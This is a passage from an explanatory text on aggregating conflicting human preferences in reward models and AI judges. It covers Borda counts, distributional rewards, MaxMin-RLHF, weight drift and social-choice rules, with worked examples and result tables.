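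They also object that Borda counts favour mediocre answers. In their example with three groups, one gets a reward of 4 from long summaries, another gets 4 from short ones, and all three get 1 from medium ones. Every other reward is 0. Long and short summaries each have a higher average reward than medium ones (1.33, against 1), but medium ones have the highest Borda count. Whether that is a defect depends on one's values, since a rule that protects the worst-off group would also pick medium summaries.

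The opposite can happen when a minority has a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, including it raises average utility by 1.2 points. But responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

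A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this prevents any method from always recovering the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) considers a more favourable case, in which people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose people pick an answer they value at 1 over one they value at 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. If each person makes only one comparison, then for any method there are still cases where the best achievable average utility is 2.5 times what the method achieves.

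### Predicting the range of people's utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of utilities for each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, as in the reward models for chatbot answers described earlier. Another gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. They then calculate how much of the variation the text explains:

r² = variance of the answers' means / (variance of the answers' means + average variance within an answer)

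An r² near 1 means that the text accounts for almost all the variation, and a low r² suggests hidden context. The test used a dataset in which half the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and half asked which was more harmless. The mean-and-variance model's r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 on both together. The drop on the combined data was a sign of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, even though the model had no information about which question each rater had answered.

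The researchers also used the distributions to choose between answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They compared the mean of each answer's predicted utilities with a cautious score, the first percentile.

| Reward model, trained on both halves | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
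| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score probabilities, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score probabilities, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious score roughly halved the single-score model's failures and lowered accuracy by 2 points. For a bell curve, the first percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the mean-and-variance version applies a large penalty for spread, of the kind other researchers use to control noise.

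Caution worked here because the researchers wanted harmlessness to take priority whenever the two aims conflicted. In the Pell Grant example, the same rule would hurt the students who need the information. Including it has a first-percentile score of −1, so if leaving it out scores 0 for everyone, the rule would leave it out.

### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* applies the egalitarian rule that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the chatbot to maximise

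min over groups (average reward for the group) − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the cost of moving away from the starting model. They first sort raters into groups. Each rater joins the group whose reward model best explains that rater's choices, each reward model then learns from its own raters, and the two steps repeat until the groups settle. During training, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward, updates the chatbot in that group's favour, and checks again.

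In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min version produced positive, short ones. This conflict was easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups.

A larger test used a 7-billion-parameter model and three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The table shows how often GPT-4, applying each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's.

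| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

*Each cell gives the first group's result, then the second group's.*

When the first group was ten times as large, the single-reward model served the second group worse than the starting model had. The max-min model avoided this and still served the first group almost as well. The best single-reward result for that group, across all the group sizes tested, was at most about one point higher than the max-min result. However, the max-min models seem to have learned from groups of equal size, so the second row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the second group gained only 2 to 8 points. Each figure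 also comes from just 50 requests, which is too few for small differences to be meaningful.

The loss in average rating can be much larger when one answer can't satisfy everyone. Choosing B over A lowers the rating by 3 points for each person in the majority and raises it by 3 for each person in the minority, so the average falls by 0.6. If only 1% of people rated A at 3 and everyone else rated it 9, the rule would still choose B, and the average would fall from 8.94 to 6.

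The result also depends on how the developer groups the raters. The method requires data on which comparisons came from the same person, and the developer must set the number of groups in advance. Careless raters could form a group of their own, and training might then optimize for preferences that nobody has.

### Separating satisfaction from weights

When a judge scores a travel plan for a group, it can misjudge how satisfied each traveller would be or shift how much each one counts. Zheng and colleagues separate these two errors. If u_i is traveller i's satisfaction and w_i is the weight the developer intends for that traveller, the judge's score is

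score = Σ (w_i + η_i)(u_i + δ_i) + ε

Here δ_i is the error in estimating the traveller's satisfaction, η_i is the drift in the traveller's weight, and ε is any remaining error. If the three kinds of error average zero and are independent, and so are the estimation errors for different travellers, the score's variance is

Σ w_i² Var(δ_i) + Var(Σ η_i u_i) + Σ Var(η_i) Var(δ_i) + Var(ε)

The first term comes from misjudging people's satisfaction and the second from changing how much they count. The third arises when both errors occur together. Because the weights must add up to 1, the second term is zero when all n travellers are equally satisfied. If the weights all drift by similar amounts, it equals

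n² / (n − 1) × Var(η) × (variance of satisfaction across travellers)

The two travellers in the earlier example would rate a plan 10 and 4, so the variance across their ratings is 9. If their weights drift with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second term is 4 × 0.01 × 9 = 0.36, so the drift alone gives the score a standard deviation of 0.6.

To measure weight drift, Zheng and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash give each traveller a satisfaction score and a weight for many rewordings of the same plan. With two travellers, the drift moved the plan's score by an average of 2.6% of its standard deviation across rewordings. With eight, the average was 14.4%, and one shift in twenty was at least 38%. Weight drift was a small part of the total variance, but it could reverse the ranking of two plans with close scores.

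Fixing the weights made scores more stable for large groups. When the judge chose the weights, the variance across rewordings rose from 0.61 with two travellers to 0.96 with eight. With equal weights and the same satisfaction scores, it rose only from 0.60 to 0.72. Averaging many runs can't replace fixing the weights, because the average still reflects the judge's typical weights, which may not be the ones the developer would choose.

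Zheng and colleagues' own method sets the weights before the judge sees any plan and gives more weight to travellers whose needs are harder to meet. In their example, three travellers have satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. With equal weights, the plan scores 0.72. Weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 lower the score to 0.55, because the traveller with the most requirements is the least satisfied.

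They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model with this reward and tested it on 650 new planning tasks.

| Reward used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| One overall score from the judge | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Separate satisfaction scores, fixed weights | 7.07 | 49.8 |

Training on the overall score made plans better on average but less fair, while the new reward improved both. The new reward's lead over the overall score in fairness rose from 2.7% on easy tasks to 11.2% on hard ones, but its lead in utility shrank from 11.2% to 5.8%. Zheng and colleagues' claim that its advantage grows with difficulty therefore holds only for fairness.

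The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because no training run changed only the weights. The new reward checked facts with tools and scored each traveller separately. Weight drift explained little of the variance in scores, so better estimates of satisfaction may account for most of the improvement.

### Four ways to choose

The main argument for the plain average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises its conditions. Each person, and society as a whole, must choose consistently between risky prospects. Society must treat everyone alike, and it must be indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. The only rule that meets these conditions is to add up individual utilities.

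Shirali and colleagues give a more practical argument. Comparisons reveal the differences between a person's rewards but not their absolute level. Adding 4 points to both of the minority's ratings would leave all its choices unchanged, but A would then score 9 with the majority and 7 with the minority, and B would score 6 and 10. Protecting the worst-off group would now favour A instead of B, while A's lead in the average would stay at 0.6. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only averages and other weighted sums avoid this problem.

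But the average doesn't reflect how welfare is distributed. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that it is the same whether half the population has a welfare of 1 and half has 0, or everyone has 0.5. Averaging also requires a common unit, since otherwise someone who uses only the ends of a rating scale has more influence than someone who stays near the middle.

Penalties for spread in ratings need no information about groups, and they discourage answers that a sizeable minority would hate. But they also penalize unusually high ratings. Suppose 90% of people rate an answer 6 and 10% rate it 10. Its average is 6.4 and its standard deviation is 1.2, so subtracting half a standard deviation gives 5.8. The penalty therefore ranks it below an answer that everyone rates 6, although nobody prefers that answer and a tenth of people would be much happier with the first.

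A group-based rule avoids that mistake and can protect a minority that would otherwise lose every time. When people only rank the answers, a simple version picks the answer that the fewest people rank last. *Optimal Voting* (2026) proves that this is the best rule of its type for the worst-off person in a large population, if people's utilities are independent. Among A, B and C, the rule picks B, the only answer that nobody ranks last.

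But a very small group can decide the outcome for everyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise that maximises the average while limiting the harm to any person or group. Someone still has to choose the limit, and the choice can change the result. The rule picks B if no group may fall below 4, but A if the limit is 2.

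The developer can also avoid choosing between conflicting preferences. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models so that the share of models preferring one answer to another matches the share of people who do, then train a chatbot on each model. The system can show the user several answers, pick the chatbot that suits the user's stated preferences, or choose one at random in proportion to its support. This suits questions of taste, but not decisions that require a single answer for everyone, such as which patient should receive a kidney.

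Halpern and colleagues also warn that extreme personalisation could create echo chambers, which is one reason they keep the number of reward models small. Asking the user has another practical drawback. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges tend to give lower scores to chatbots that ask for clarification.

### What variance leaves out

Even a perfect measurement of the variance in people's ratings would not identify the groups. If 75% of people rated an answer 8.3 and 25% rated it 1.5, its average would be 6.6 and its standard deviation 2.9, the same as A's. But the unhappy group would be smaller and much worse off than A's. A bell curve with no distinct groups could also have that mean and standard deviation. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that human ratings often form clusters or opposite camps, so the shape of the distribution matters in practice.

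Some methods for estimating the variance assume that such camps don't exist. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons alone can't fix the size of the spread, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They therefore add two labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve that match the shares above each threshold, the standard deviation is

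s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

If 84% of people put an answer above a threshold of 4 and 50% put it above a threshold of 7, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the estimated spread s is 3. For answer A, the same 60% of people put it above both thresholds, so the two z values are equal and the formula divides by zero. In the experiments, the extra labels also came from reward models and AI judges, so the estimated spread may not match the spread among people.

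Variance on single items also doesn't show whether the same people keep losing. Suppose people split 60/40 on two questions, and the chatbot follows the majority each time. If the splits are unrelated, 16% of people lose both times, compared with 40% if the same people are in the minority on both questions. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many different mixtures of people can produce the same vote shares, so anonymous data can't distinguish these cases.

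Shirali and colleagues prove that standard methods can't reliably estimate the variance between groups from anonymous comparisons, but can from pairs of comparisons by the same person. If everyone chooses A over B with a probability of 60%, independently each time, 36% of people will choose A twice. If 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, 60% will choose A twice. The difference between the observed share and 36% measures the stable disagreement between people.

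Even stable groups do not necessarily deserve equal weight. Each group's share depends on who is counted in the population, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling labels from an unrepresentative set of contractors is already a rule about whose preferences count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a system need not support every preference people express, but developers should report which ones they exclude and who decided. If the 40% who dislike A object to its accurate description of a vaccine, a developer might reasonably give their ratings less weight than if A had insulted them.

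An AI judge's vote share makes the choice harder because it may not match the share in any human population. If the true share of people who rate A a 9 is 50% instead of 60%, A's average falls to 6, the same as B's. On moral dilemmas, the best single models tested by Russo and colleagues were off by more than 20 percentage points on average.
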